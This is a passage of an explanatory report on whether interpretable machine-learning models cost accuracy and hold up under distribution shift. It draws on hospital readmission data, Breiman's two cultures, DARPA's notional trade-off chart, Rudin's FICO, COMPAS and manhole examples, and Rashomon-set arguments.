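# Do interpretable models cost accuracy, and do they hold up better when data change?

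## Interpretable models, black boxes and changing data: the terms of the question

Interpretable machine learning means building predictive models that a person can follow from input to output. Designers of these models constrain their form, for instance to a short list of rules or a weighted sum of a few measurements. A black-box model, such as a deep neural network or a large collection of decision trees, has no such constraint and is too complicated for anyone to trace by hand. Two claims about the choice between them are common.

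One is that interpretability costs accuracy. In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, started from a version of it: the most accurate kinds of model are usually unintelligible, and the intelligible ones are often much less accurate. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, replied that this is a myth, and that a gain in interpretability does not "necessarily" mean a loss of accuracy. The word "necessarily" matters. Rudin's firmest statements concern tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns whose columns have a meaning, such as age or blood pressure. (A related argument turns on the Rashomon set, which is all the models in a given class whose error is within a small margin of the best one.)

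The other claim is that interpretable models are more robust, meaning they hold up better when the data change after training. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) give one reason to expect this: smooth, simply structured models may extrapolate more gracefully than flexible ones. They knew of no earlier systematic test of this idea for the family of models they study.

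These claims are logically independent. Suppose a rule list and a neural network are equally accurate at one hospital because both rely on the same quirk in its records. Interpretability has not reduced accuracy there, but both models will fail at a hospital without the quirk. If instead the rule list is five points less accurate at the first hospital but loses no accuracy at the second, interpretability has reduced accuracy and improved robustness. Leblanc and Germain (2024), in *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, list robustness and reliability among the properties that people hope to get from interpretability but that it does not ensure by itself.

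### Seven models for one hospital

Caruana and colleagues worked with a large hospital that wanted to predict which patients would return within 30 days of discharge. Hospitals with unusually high readmission rates pay a financial penalty. They trained models on data from 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested them on data from 100,823 patients from 2013. The data included 3,956 features, or inputs, for each patient, such as laboratory results, summaries of doctors' notes and details of earlier stays. Of these patients, 8.91 per cent returned within 30 days.

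A *sparse linear model* multiplies each of a few features by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For a yes-or-no outcome the usual version is logistic regression, where the sum is a risk score s on the log-odds scale, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A score of 0 means 50 per cent and a score of −2.2 means about 10 per cent. A person can read off how much one more hospital visit adds to the score, other things being equal. But every visit has to add the same amount, so a single weight can't represent a risk that rises with a few visits and falls with many. In the readmission data, a few recent outpatient visits were associated with higher risk, but 100 or 200 in a year were associated with lower risk, since many of those patients were on dialysis and under regular care.

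A *decision tree* is a branching series of questions, such as whether a patient is over 80 or had more than three admissions in the past year, that ends in a predicted risk. Anyone can trace one patient's path and see which answer would have changed the result. A tree three questions deep has at most eight endpoints, so a reader can also understand it as a whole. A tree ten questions deep can have 1,024, and although each path is still easy to follow, nobody can hold the whole tree in mind.

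A *rule list* is a chain of if-then statements in which the first one that matches a case determines the prediction. Rudin gives an example with three rules that predicts re-arrest from age and number of past crimes. A hospital's list might begin with "if more than ten admissions in the past year, predict return", and a nurse could memorise the whole list. But everyone a rule applies to gets the same prediction. A later rule also makes little sense on its own, because it applies only to patients whom the earlier rules missed.

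A *generalized additive model* (GAM) replaces the fixed weights with curves:

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a baseline, x₁ to xₙ are the patient's features, and each fᵢ is a curve that the training procedure fits to the data. If all the curves are straight lines, this is a linear model again. A curve for outpatient visits can make the score rise and then fall as visits increase, and a doctor can look at the plot. A GAM cannot represent an interaction between features, such as a drug that matters only in old age. A *GA2M* therefore adds terms for selected pairs of features, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), each of which can be shown as a heat map. The best-known version is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues released as free software in *InterpretML* (2019). To make a prediction, the software looks up one number per term and adds them.

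The GA2M gave one of the hospital's patients a 93 per cent chance of readmission. The largest contributions to the score came from 40 inpatient visits in total (+0.31), 19 in the past year (+0.30), 10 in the past six months (+0.28) and 4 in the past three months (+0.21), followed by large doses of an antibiotic (+0.20) and of a heart drug (+0.19). A doctor can make sense of that list, but it explains only part of the score. The six contributions add up to about 1.5, which on its own would raise an average patient's risk from 9 per cent to roughly 30. The rest of the increase comes from other terms among the model's 4,456. The terms also don't identify causes. Caruana and colleagues point out that the model links high doses of a drug with readmission, but a clinician has to work out why.

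*Gradient-boosted trees* are the usual black box for tabular data. The training procedure fits a small tree, fits a second to the errors of the first, and carries on, often for hundreds of rounds. The prediction is the sum of all the trees. Any one tree is readable. The sum is not, because a feature such as age turns up in many trees and in different company each time, so there is no one curve for the effect of age. The EBM also comes out of boosting. Its training procedure, however, works on one feature at a time, and so everything it learns about age collapses into a single plot. (It fits the pair terms separately.)

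A *neural network* passes the features through layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to them. An engineer can read every weight, but a single weight has no meaning that a doctor could check. Researchers have tried to make networks easier to interpret, especially for images and text. One approach, the concept bottleneck model, is a network that first predicts human-named concepts and then predicts the answer from those alone. Another, the sparse autoencoder, expresses a network's internal activity as a few active features, many of which a person can label.

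People also use "black box" for a model that is secret. Rudin's definition covers both complicated and secret models. The standard example of a secret model is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest. A secret formula may be simple, and a neural network is hard to follow even when it is published. In this report, "black box" means a complicated model, and secret models are labelled as secret.

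### Explanations after the fact

A *post-hoc explanation* is a separate account, produced after training, of why a black-box model gave a prediction. One common way to explain a hospital neural network's prediction for a patient is to fit a simple linear model to the network's outputs for similar cases.

Rudin objects that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box everywhere, the hospital could discard the black box and use the explanation. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case in ten. How much this matters surely depends on whether anyone can identify those cases, and with a black box there is usually no independent way to check.

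An explanation can also match a model's predictions but misdescribe how the model computes them. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the American data that Rudin has studied, so a rule that mentions race could reproduce the outputs of a model that never uses it. In Rudin's view, the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

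Leblanc and Germain share many of these worries, but they do not want to give up explanations. Even a very readable model leaves some questions unanswered, such as which training cases influenced it most. They would rather apply explanation methods to interpretable models, where a person can check the explanation against the model itself. For the two claims at issue here, a black box with an explanation attached still counts as a black box.

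### How interpretable is a model?

There is no agreed measure of interpretability. Rudin thinks there cannot be an all-purpose definition, because what counts as understandable differs between fields. Leblanc and Germain say it also depends on who is judging. Studies therefore use stand-ins, such as the number of features, non-zero weights or terms, or the size of a tree. Dimitriadis and colleagues describe a comparison by Kruschel and co-authors that scored models on six properties: additivity, sparsity, linearity, smoothness, monotonicity (whether the prediction only ever rises, or only ever falls, as a feature increases) and whether a person can plot the model.

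The stand-ins can give very different results for the same model. The readmission GA2M is additive, and a person can plot every term. But it has 4,456 terms, and Rudin cites the old psychological estimate that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two. Caruana and colleagues argue that the model is intelligible because often fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient. Whether that counts as interpretable is partly a matter of taste, and a study that counts terms will rate this model as much less interpretable than one that checks only whether the terms add up.

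Small models can mislead too. Leblanc and Germain imagine a formula that predicts the age of a house as 8 years, plus 10 if it has fewer than three bathrooms, plus 2 if it is worth less than $400,000. Anyone can apply the formula, but it does not show which feature matters more for accuracy. If only one house in a hundred has fewer than three bathrooms, the 10-year term rarely applies. Tests in which people try to use a model or predict its output measure understanding better than any count of the model's parts.

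### How accurate is a model?

Accuracy in the narrow sense is the share of correct predictions on held-out data, which are cases not used in training. A poor model can have high accuracy when the outcome is rare. About 9 per cent of the hospital's patients return, so a program that predicts "no return" for everyone is right about 91 per cent of the time.

Medical studies therefore often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC, or AUROC in some papers). This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the event than to a random patient without it (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*). A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On the readmission data, the AUC was 0.7523 for logistic regression, 0.7833 for the GA2M and 0.7835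 for boosted trees.

The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 40 per cent of the patients it gives a 40 per cent risk will have the outcome. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of a cancer model's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, although women at extremely high risk would then appear to be at almost none.

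Held-out data can differ from the training data. Caruana and colleagues tested on patients from a later year. Van Calster and colleagues would count such a test as external validation, the stricter kind, because patients and practice may have changed in the meantime.

### When the data change

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later used on. Any of three things can change: how common each kind of patient is, p(x); how common the outcome is, p(y); and how often patients with given features have the outcome, p(y|x).

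In *covariate shift*, p(x) changes, so the model is applied to different patients. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) gives the example of a model developed on adults and evaluated on children. Patients can also differ greatly between ordinary hospitals. *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings* reports an average AUC of 0.94 for classifiers trained to predict which hospital a patient came from. The AUC would have been about 0.5 if the patients had been alike.

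In *label shift*, p(y) changes. If a hospital's readmission rate rises from 9 to 15 per cent, a model calibrated to the old rate will tend to underestimate risk. According to Wan and colleagues, the usual fix is to adjust the baseline (b in the formula above). This requires a good estimate of the new rate, which is hard to get while the model is in daily use.

In *concept shift*, p(y|x) changes, so patients with the same features have different outcomes. For example, the hospital might start phoning everyone a week after discharge, and patients who would once have come back now stay at home. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained on COVID-19 patients from before vaccination, which would dangerously overestimate the risk of death once most people were vaccinated.

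*Correlation shift* occurs when a *spurious feature*, an input that predicts the outcome in the training data, stops predicting it in new data. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with handwritten digits coloured red or green. Colour correlates with the correct label in the training images, and the correlation reverses in the test images. In a hospital, the sickest patients might all be discharged from one ward, so the ward's code would predict readmission very well until managers reorganised the wards. Similarly, some medical imaging models depend on artefacts of a particular scanner instead of signs of disease, according to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*.

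Correlation shift overlaps with concept shift, because the relation between the ward code and the outcome has changed. It differs in that the real causes of readmission work as before, so a model that used only those would still be right. Ye and colleagues contrast correlation shift with *diversity shift*, in which the new cases have features that never occurred in training. Diversity shift is close to an extreme form of covariate shift.

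Changes in real data seldom fit a single category. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) followed a neural network that predicted deaths among 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. When the number of certain blood tests run at one hospital changed, the model's AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. A switch to a more sensitive heart test at two other hospitals produced no detectable shift. Models transferred from academic hospitals to community hospitals but not the other way.

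### The shift gap

*In-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on new cases like the training data, and *out-of-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on cases drawn after a shift. The *shift gap* is in-distribution accuracy minus out-of-distribution accuracy. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) measures this gap on 15 prediction tasks, but subtracts in the opposite order, so its gaps are negative. One task was to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The shifted test patients had entered hospital by a different route from the training patients, and a well-tuned boosted-tree model was 5.94 percentage points less accurate on them than on new patients like those in the training data.

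A model can have a small gap and still predict badly. Predictions made by tossing a coin, for example, have no gap. If an interpretable model falls from 80 to 75 per cent accuracy after a shift and a black box falls from 90 to 80, the interpretable model has the smaller gap, 5 points against 10. But out of 1,000 patients seen after the shift, it gets 250 wrong and the black box gets 200 wrong. The interpretable model is "more robust" if that means losing less accuracy, but not if it means predicting better in the new conditions.

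This worry has some experimental support. Gardner and colleagues also tested a range of training methods that other researchers had designed to protect models against shift. They found weak evidence that several of these methods narrowed the gap, and the methods tended to do so by lowering in-distribution accuracy without improving accuracy out of distribution. A hospital that picked one of them for its small gap would have lost accuracy on its usual patients without gaining any on new ones.

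## The case that interpretability costs accuracy

The belief that interpretability reduces accuracy rests partly on experience and partly on a short mathematical argument. Much of the experience comes from Leo Breiman, an American statistician who spent thirteen years as a consultant before joining the University of California, Berkeley. He helped invent both a leading interpretable method, the CART decision tree (1984), and a leading black-box method, the random forest.

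Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided statisticians into two cultures. He put 98 per cent of them in the first, which assumed that nature produces data by a process of a known form, such as a linear equation plus random noise, and estimated the numbers in the equation. The second treated the process as unknown and looked for any algorithm that predicted well. Breiman sided with the second. He granted that the first culture's models gave a simple picture, but he thought they usually lost accuracy on complex data such as medical records.

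He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. He had once shown a group of Colorado judges a large tree from his study of delays in criminal trials. One branch separated out District N, where cases took longer. On the way out, he heard one judge tell another that he had always known the people in District N were dragging their feet.

A random forest combines the votes of 50 or 100 trees, each built with some randomness in the choice of questions. Breiman compared forests with single CART trees on ten data sets, and the forests made fewer errors on all ten. The error rate fell from 12.4 to 3.4 per cent for recognising letters of the alphabet, from 5.9 to 2.9 per cent for breast cancer, and only from 25.3 to 24.2 per cent for diabetes. Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, since nobody can work through the votes of 100 trees.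 He called this conflict the Occam dilemma, after the maxim that simpler is better, and wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods."

He advised statisticians to pursue accuracy first and try to understand the model afterwards. He argued that conclusions drawn from a model describe the model's mechanism, and may be wrong about nature if the model imitates nature badly. A doctor might therefore learn less about a disease from a readable equation that predicts poorly than from an accurate black box that someone has examined carefully. For this reason, he thought statisticians who kept their actual goals in view faced no dilemma.

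### DARPA's chart

Fifteen years later the same idea shaped a research programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA wanted AI systems whose decisions intelligence analysts and operators of autonomous vehicles could understand. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), refers to "an inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. The most accurate methods, such as deep learning, are often the hardest to explain, while methods such as decision trees are the easiest to explain but less accurate.

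The next day Gunning (2016), the programme's manager, showed prospective applicants a chart of this tension in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. It plots prediction accuracy against explainability. Model families lie along a downward-sloping line, with deep learning at the accurate end, decision trees at the explainable end, and others such as random forests in between. The axes have no numbers, and Gunning labelled the chart "notional".

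DARPA thought the line could be moved. Its programme aimed to make models more explainable while keeping most of their accuracy. DARPA proposed funding work on deep networks that learn explainable features, on better interpretable models, and on approximate explanations of black boxes. One interpretable method it cited as promising was a kind of rule list that Rudin had helped develop. The chart became better known than the rest of the programme's plans. *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) reproduces a version of it as a widely shared picture of the trade-off.

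### The subset argument

Breiman's results and DARPA's chart could both be accidents of the methods available at the time. The mathematical argument does not depend on any particular method. Let F be all the models a developer is willing to consider, and let S be the interpretable ones among them. Let R(f) be the true error of a model f, meaning the probability that it is wrong about a new case. Then

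min R(f) over S ≥ min R(f) over F

If a class of models F contains every model in a class S, the best model in F is at least as accurate as the best model in S. For example, a linear model is a neural network with no hidden layers, so the best neural network is at least as accurate as the best linear model.

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, based a formal study on this inequality. They left interpretability undefined and assumed only that somebody has judged each model to be interpretable or not, without looking at the training data. They then asked what happens when training is restricted to the approved models.

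The argument is weak because it holds for any subset of models. If a hospital banned every model that used a patient's postcode, the same inequality would follow. It therefore doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by requiring interpretability, or whether any is lost, since the two sides may be equal. According to Fazelpour, requiring interpretability reduces accuracy only if the Rashomon set of near-best models contains no interpretable one. The argument that the trade-off is a myth relies on this set often being large. The inequality also requires one set to contain the other. It can't be used to rank decision trees against neural networks of a given size, as the chart does, because neither family contains the other.

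### Learning from limited data

In practice nobody gets the best model in a set. Developers get whatever model training finds from a limited number of cases. Write f̂ for that model. Its true error has two parts:

R(f̂) = min R(f) + [R(f̂) − min R(f)]

where the minimum is over the set that training chooses from. The first part is the *approximation error*, the error of the best model in the set, which more data cannot reduce. The second is the *estimation error*, the extra error that comes from ending up with a worse model than the best. The subset argument applies only to the approximation error. If restricting the choice to S lowers the estimation error by more than it raises the approximation error, the interpretable model wins.

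The difference can be large. Suppose a hospital records ten independent yes-or-no features, each true of half the patients. Only the first is related to readmission. Patients who have it return 90 per cent of the time, and the others return 10 per cent of the time. Let S contain the rules that use a single feature. Let F contain every possible rule, including those that make a separate prediction for each of the 1,024 combinations of features. The same rule is best in both sets, and its error is 10 per cent.

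With 1,024 patients to train on, the one useful feature is easy to find, so the one-feature rule has an error of 10 per cent. A second model predicts the majority outcome for each combination of features and guesses where there is no majority. It has on average one patient per combination to learn from, and its true error is about 29 per cent, of which 10 points are approximation error and 19 are estimation error. With a hundred times as many patients, the estimation error nearly disappears and the two models tie.

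Dziugaite and colleagues give a general reason why a smaller set of models can help. Suppose training picks the model with the fewest errors on the training data, and let g be the largest gap between training error and true error for any model in the set. The chosen model may look up to g better than it is, and the truly best model up to g worse, so the estimation error is at most 2g. A subset cannot have a larger g than the full set, so enforcing interpretability never weakens this guarantee and may tighten it. The guarantee covers only the worst case, so the estimation error can still rise on a particular data set.

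Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that reports of a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy are compatible with reports of interpretable models performing better. They also explain that requiring interpretability can increase computing time, because a short logical formula that fits the data can be intractable to find even when a longer one is easy to find.

If each split in Breiman's forests uses one feature, a single enormous tree could reproduce a forest's votes exactly, so the forest's advantage over trees of unlimited size cannot come from approximation error. It probably comes mostly from the instability of single trees. Breiman found that removing a random 2 or 3 per cent of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same error, and voting averages out these differences. A tree small enough to read, however, may be unable to represent the pattern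 at all.

### When the constraint rules out the answer

Approximation error can prevent a model from learning anything. Suppose half of a hospital's patients take drug A, half take drug B regardless of whether they take A, and the patients who return are those who take exactly one of the two. This pattern is called *exclusive-or*.

| Drug A | Drug B | Returns? | Fitted additive model | Tree of depth two |
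|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 50% risk | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | 50% risk | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | 50% risk | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | 50% risk | No |

An additive model, such as a GAM, adds one contribution for drug A to another for drug B. Half of the patients on drug A return, and so do half of those not on it, so drug A alone does not help predict who returns. The same is true of drug B. Standard training for probabilities therefore sets both contributions to zero and gives every patient a 50 per cent risk of returning. The model is 50 per cent accurate, no better than chance, and adding more patients to the data would not improve it.

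(A developer who ignored probabilities and cared only about the number of right answers could reach 75 per cent by getting one of the four groups wrong. No additive model gets all four right. In any such model, the scores in the first and last rows have the same sum as the scores in the two middle rows, whereas a perfect model would need one sum to be negative and the other positive.)

A tree of depth two splits on drug A, then on drug B, and predicts every case correctly. A GA2M can do the same with a single heat map. Both are easy to read. The 50-point loss comes from requiring an additive model, and someone who had required only an interpretable one would have lost no accuracy. An estimate of how much accuracy is lost to interpretability therefore means little unless one knows which constraint the researchers imposed.

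### Putting a number on the price

Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, proposed a way to measure how much a given constraint reduces accuracy. They start from the observation that people read a model piece by piece. Each piece, which they call an *interpretable step*, might be a changed weight in a linear model or an added question in a tree. The simplest measure of a model's complexity is the number of steps needed to build it from nothing. An algorithm finds the model with the lowest error at each level of complexity. The results form a curve that shows the price of a simple model, meaning its extra error.

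Counting steps misses something, as their toy example shows. The best linear formula for a child's age, in standardised units, is 2.12 times height minus 0.94 times weight, with an error of 0.25. Someone who reads the height term first has a partial model with an error of 1.13. Someone who reads the weight term first learns that heavier children are younger. That partial model has an error of 4.74, which is worse than the 2.04 of an empty model. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore also score a model by the errors along the way:

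L = γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … + γᴷc_K

Here c₁ to c_K are the errors after each step, and lower scores are better. The measure favours models with few steps when γ is very large, and models whose first steps are already accurate when γ is close to zero. The accuracy given up for readability therefore depends on how the formula defines readability.

In an example with real data, the loss of accuracy was small. Bertsimas and colleagues predicted average test scores at Californian schools, starting with a model that used only the share of pupils who qualify for reduced-price lunches. Its error was 0.122. In four steps, they added the district's average income, corrected the weight on lunches, added the share of pupils learning English and added spending per pupil. The error fell to 0.097, and the lowest possible for a linear model was 0.095. But this compares linear models only with each other, and it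 measures error on the same schools used to fit the weights, so it leaves out estimation error.

### Interpretable for some cases only

A developer can use different kinds of model for different cases. In *Hybrid Predictive Model*, Wang and Lin (2019) first send each case to a small interpretable model, such as one or two rules. If a rule applies, it gives the prediction; otherwise the case goes to a black box. They define *transparency* as the share of cases that the interpretable model handles, and call the plot of accuracy against transparency an efficient frontier.

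| Data set | Best black box | Best small rule model or tree | Accuracy as transparency rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census (income) | 86.2% | 85.0% | Almost flat up to 50% transparency |
| Juvenile delinquency | 90.4% | 88.6% | Slightly higher at 80%, then a rapid fall |
| Coupon use | 77.4% | 67.8% | Steady fall |
| Police stop-and-frisk | 70.2% | 67.9% | Steady fall |

These frontiers are perhaps the closest thing to DARPA's chart drawn with real data, although transparency is not the same as explainability. Only two of the four fall steadily. On the delinquency data, two rules with seven conditions in total handled 80 per cent of cases, and the hybrid was 90.6 per cent accurate, no worse than the black box alone. On the census data, one hybrid used two rules for 71.6 per cent of people and was 85.0 per cent accurate. But a decision tree with fewer than 30 endpoints was just as accurate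 without any black box, although the hybrid's rules were much shorter.

Rafique, Wang and Lin (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Linear Competitors*, built a similar hybrid from linear models, one for each possible outcome. A linear model makes the prediction only if its score beats all the others by a set threshold. The black box handles the remaining cases, which lie near the boundary between outcomes, where linear models make most of their mistakes. Lowering the thresholds gives more cases to the linear models, possibly with some loss of accuracy, and setting them to zero gives the linear models every case. This uses both kinds of model well, but the people whose cases are most doubtful, and who may most want a reason, get a prediction that nobody can follow.

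### Rudin's objection to the chart

Rudin complains that DARPA's chart did not come from any data and that its axes have no units. It is also unclear which algorithms belong on it. Rudin argues that it would be unfair to compare CART, from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. Removing parts of a complex model until it gets worse will produce a falling line, but an analyst would not look for a good simple model that way. The chart also seems to be drawn for a fixed data set, whereas analysts normally improve their data after seeing a model's results.

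DARPA's staff never claimed that the chart was based on data. When Gunning and Aha reprinted it in 2019 in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, they again called it notional. They also stated the claim more cautiously than before, writing that there "seems to be" an inherent tension between accuracy and interpretability.

Breiman did have data, but his simple models also came from old algorithms. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out that they were linear models and CART trees. CART picks questions one at a time by rules of thumb, without searching for the best overall tree. In the two-drug example, the first question brings no improvement, so a procedure that required an immediate gain would stop even though a perfect tree exists. Modern software can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes.

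Breiman heard a similar objection in 2001 from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac. Hoadley's readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same test data. Breiman answered that the scorecard was an exception.

None of this affects the subset argument, which does not rely on the chart or on CART. Given enough data, and training that finds the best model in each set, an interpretable model can tie with the best model overall but cannot beat it. This does not mean that accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to read, or that the gap is big enough for a hospital to notice.

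## The case that the trade-off is mostly a myth

Under the subset argument, the best interpretable model can still tie with the best model of any kind. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that ties or near-ties are common. In 2018 Rudin called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must always conflict. A single tie would be enough to prove that, but Rudin also makes a broader claim. When data are structured and have meaningful features, Rudin writes, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex classifiers (deep networks, boosted trees, random forests) and much simpler ones (logistic regression, rule lists).

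Rudin adds that this holds "after preprocessing". The qualification matters because an analyst who has split age into bands has already given logistic regression some of the flexibility of a GAM. She also allows that some high-stakes application might need a complete black box, but she had not met such an application in her own work on healthcare, criminal justice, electricity supply and credit.

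She bases her case on scores, on what happened when engineers could read a model, and on a mathematical argument that simple, accurate models should exist.

### Similar scores from different algorithms

Machine-learning papers often report that a new method beats the old ones, which seems to contradict the claim that algorithms perform alike. Rudin attributes these results to the way researchers publish. Reviewers often reject papers that report small gains or none, so researchers have reason to leave out data sets on which their method does badly and to tune it more carefully than its rivals. She also says that changing the settings of one algorithm can move its score more than switching to another algorithm would. All this is plausible, but it is mostly one researcher's judgement of her field, and large benchmarks are a better test of it.

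Her best-documented example is a competition. In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO gave entrants data on people's credit histories and asked them to predict who would default on a loan. The instructions were to build a black box and then explain it, because the organisers did not expect an interpretable model to be accurate enough. Rudin's team entered an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and it won the competition's FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, give scores for seven kinds of model on these data, which have 23 features. The table shows averages over ten test folds, with the variation between folds for accuracy. (A support vector machine looks for the boundary that separates two outcomes by the widest margin.)

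| Model | Form | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive risk model | Interpretable | 73.8% ± 2.0 | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | Weighted sum | 73.1% ± 2.3 | 0.801 |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | Black box | 72.7% ± 2.3 | 0.799 |
| Boosted trees | Black box | 72.3% ± 2.4 | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | Black box | 72.2% ± 2.2 | 0.792 |
| Support vector machine, straight boundary | Weighted sum | 72.0% ± 2.9 | 0.795 |
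| Random forest | Black box | 69.7% ± 1.7 | 0.757 |

The two-layer model at the top scores each category of features, such as late payments, separately and then combines the category scores with another small model. Its lead means little because results vary so much between folds, but there is no sign that black-box models do better either. Rudin and colleagues also found a decision tree with seven endpoints that was about 72 per cent accurate and a GAM without interactions that was 72.3 per cent accurate.

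These models perform equally well although they use the data quite differently. When Rudin and colleagues shuffled an outside agency's risk score among applicants, the boosted trees' loss (a measure of error) rose by 18 per cent, while the two-layer model's rose by only 1 per cent.

According to Rudin's own theory, described below, ties are most likely when outcomes are hard to predict, which would make FICO's data a favourable test of her claim. Rudin and colleagues remark that the applicants seem unusually difficult to predict, and no model in the table does better than 74 per cent. Success there is then weaker evidence about data on which some model reaches 95 per cent, although Rudin and colleagues treat FICO's data as a hard test because the organisers had thought interpretable models would fail on it.

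Rudin also relies on a comparison between a rule list and COMPAS, a tool that predicts re-arrest using a secret formula. The rule list predicts an arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its rates of true and false alarms were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

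A program called CORELS found the list by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, for example, the program adds a rule only if the rule cuts the training error by at least one percentage point. Unlike CART, which picks questions one at a time, CORELS uses theorems to discard whole families of lists without testing them, and it can prove that no remaining list has a better score. On the Broward County data, this took less than a minute.

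The tie in accuracy between COMPAS and a simple public model cannot show whether interpretability reduces accuracy, because COMPAS may also be simple. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if the company published it. Two other studies she cites are more relevant. They compared standard machine learning with interpretable methods for predicting re-offending and found them about equally accurate.

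The COMPAS comparison suggests that the extra questions add little, and a long form also leaves more room for data-entry errors. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1 per cent of the entries, most forms will contain an error. With 130 independent entries, about 73 per cent of forms would (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

### Manholes in New York

In 2007 Rudin began working on New York City's electrical grid, where her team had to predict fires and explosions in manholes. The messy data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers, accounting records for cables going back to the nineteenth century, and results from a new inspection programme.

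On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent. According to Rudin's 2025 account, boosting and support vector machines did not improve on logistic regression. The power engineers could read a logistic regression, however, and their comments on it exposed faults in the data and false assumptions about how the data had been produced. The team made repairs, built new features and trained again, and accuracy rose significantly. The most accurate models at the end were sparse and used features built along the way.

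The subset argument applies to a fixed dataset, but in a real project the analysts can change the data. If a readable model helps them find mistakes in the data, it can lead to better predictions than a black box trained on the uncorrected records.

But a team could use a logistic regression to find errors in the data, correct them and then train a black box, such as boosted trees, on the result. Rudin's story is therefore stronger evidence for using readable models during development than for using one at the end, although she reports that in this case the sparse models were also the best final ones.

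Nobody ran the project twice, once with each kind of model. The closest thing to a comparison is in *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report by the professional society INFORMS on a keynote talk Rudin gave at its conference. According to the report, the team first built black boxes that looked accurate, but the engineers could not understand the recommendations or troubleshoot the models. The team then replaced them with interpretable models, and accuracy improved. By then the team had presumably also learned a good deal about manholes, which may explain some of the gain.

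### Counting the good models

Rudin does not think the ties are a coincidence. Breiman had noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) made the effect measurable.

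Let F be a class of models, let R̂(f) be the error of model f on the training data, and let f̂ be the model in F with the lowest training error. Choose a margin θ, such as one percentage point. Then

Rashomon set = { f in F : R̂(f) ≤ R̂(f̂) + θ }

Rashomon ratio = (size of the Rashomon set) / (size of F)

Size means the number of models if the class is finite, and a volume if the models have continuous weights. Suppose a hospital considers 10,000 decision trees and the best has an error of 20 per cent. If θ is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every tree with an error of 21 per cent or less. If there are 300 such trees, the ratio is 3 per cent.

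The intuition is that if many models are nearly as good as the best, a simple one is likely to be among them. Semenova and colleagues consider 100,000 models, of which at least 1 per cent are nearly as good as the best. They calculate that if 526 of these models, picked at random, are the simple ones, then with at least 99 per cent probability the simple group contains a good model and its lowest training error is close to the lowest true error among all the models. If 5 per cent of the models are good, 104 simple ones are enough.

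They concede that simple models are never a random sample. If all the simple models are in a part of the class where models perform poorly, none of them will be good, however many good models there are elsewhere. Their packing argument replaces random sampling with an assumption about where the simple models are.

Suppose every good complex model has a simple model within some distance δ, where distance is how much two models' predictions differ. If we pick as many good models as possible that are all more than 2δ apart and draw a ball of radius δ around each, the balls cannot overlap. Each ball contains at least one simple model, so there are at least as many simple models as balls. A larger Rashomon set has room for more balls, so it must contain more simple models.

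The argument also requires a smooth loss, meaning that a small change in a model's predictions changes its measured error only slightly. If the error changes by at most K for each unit of distance, a simple model within δ of a good one is at most Kδ worse.

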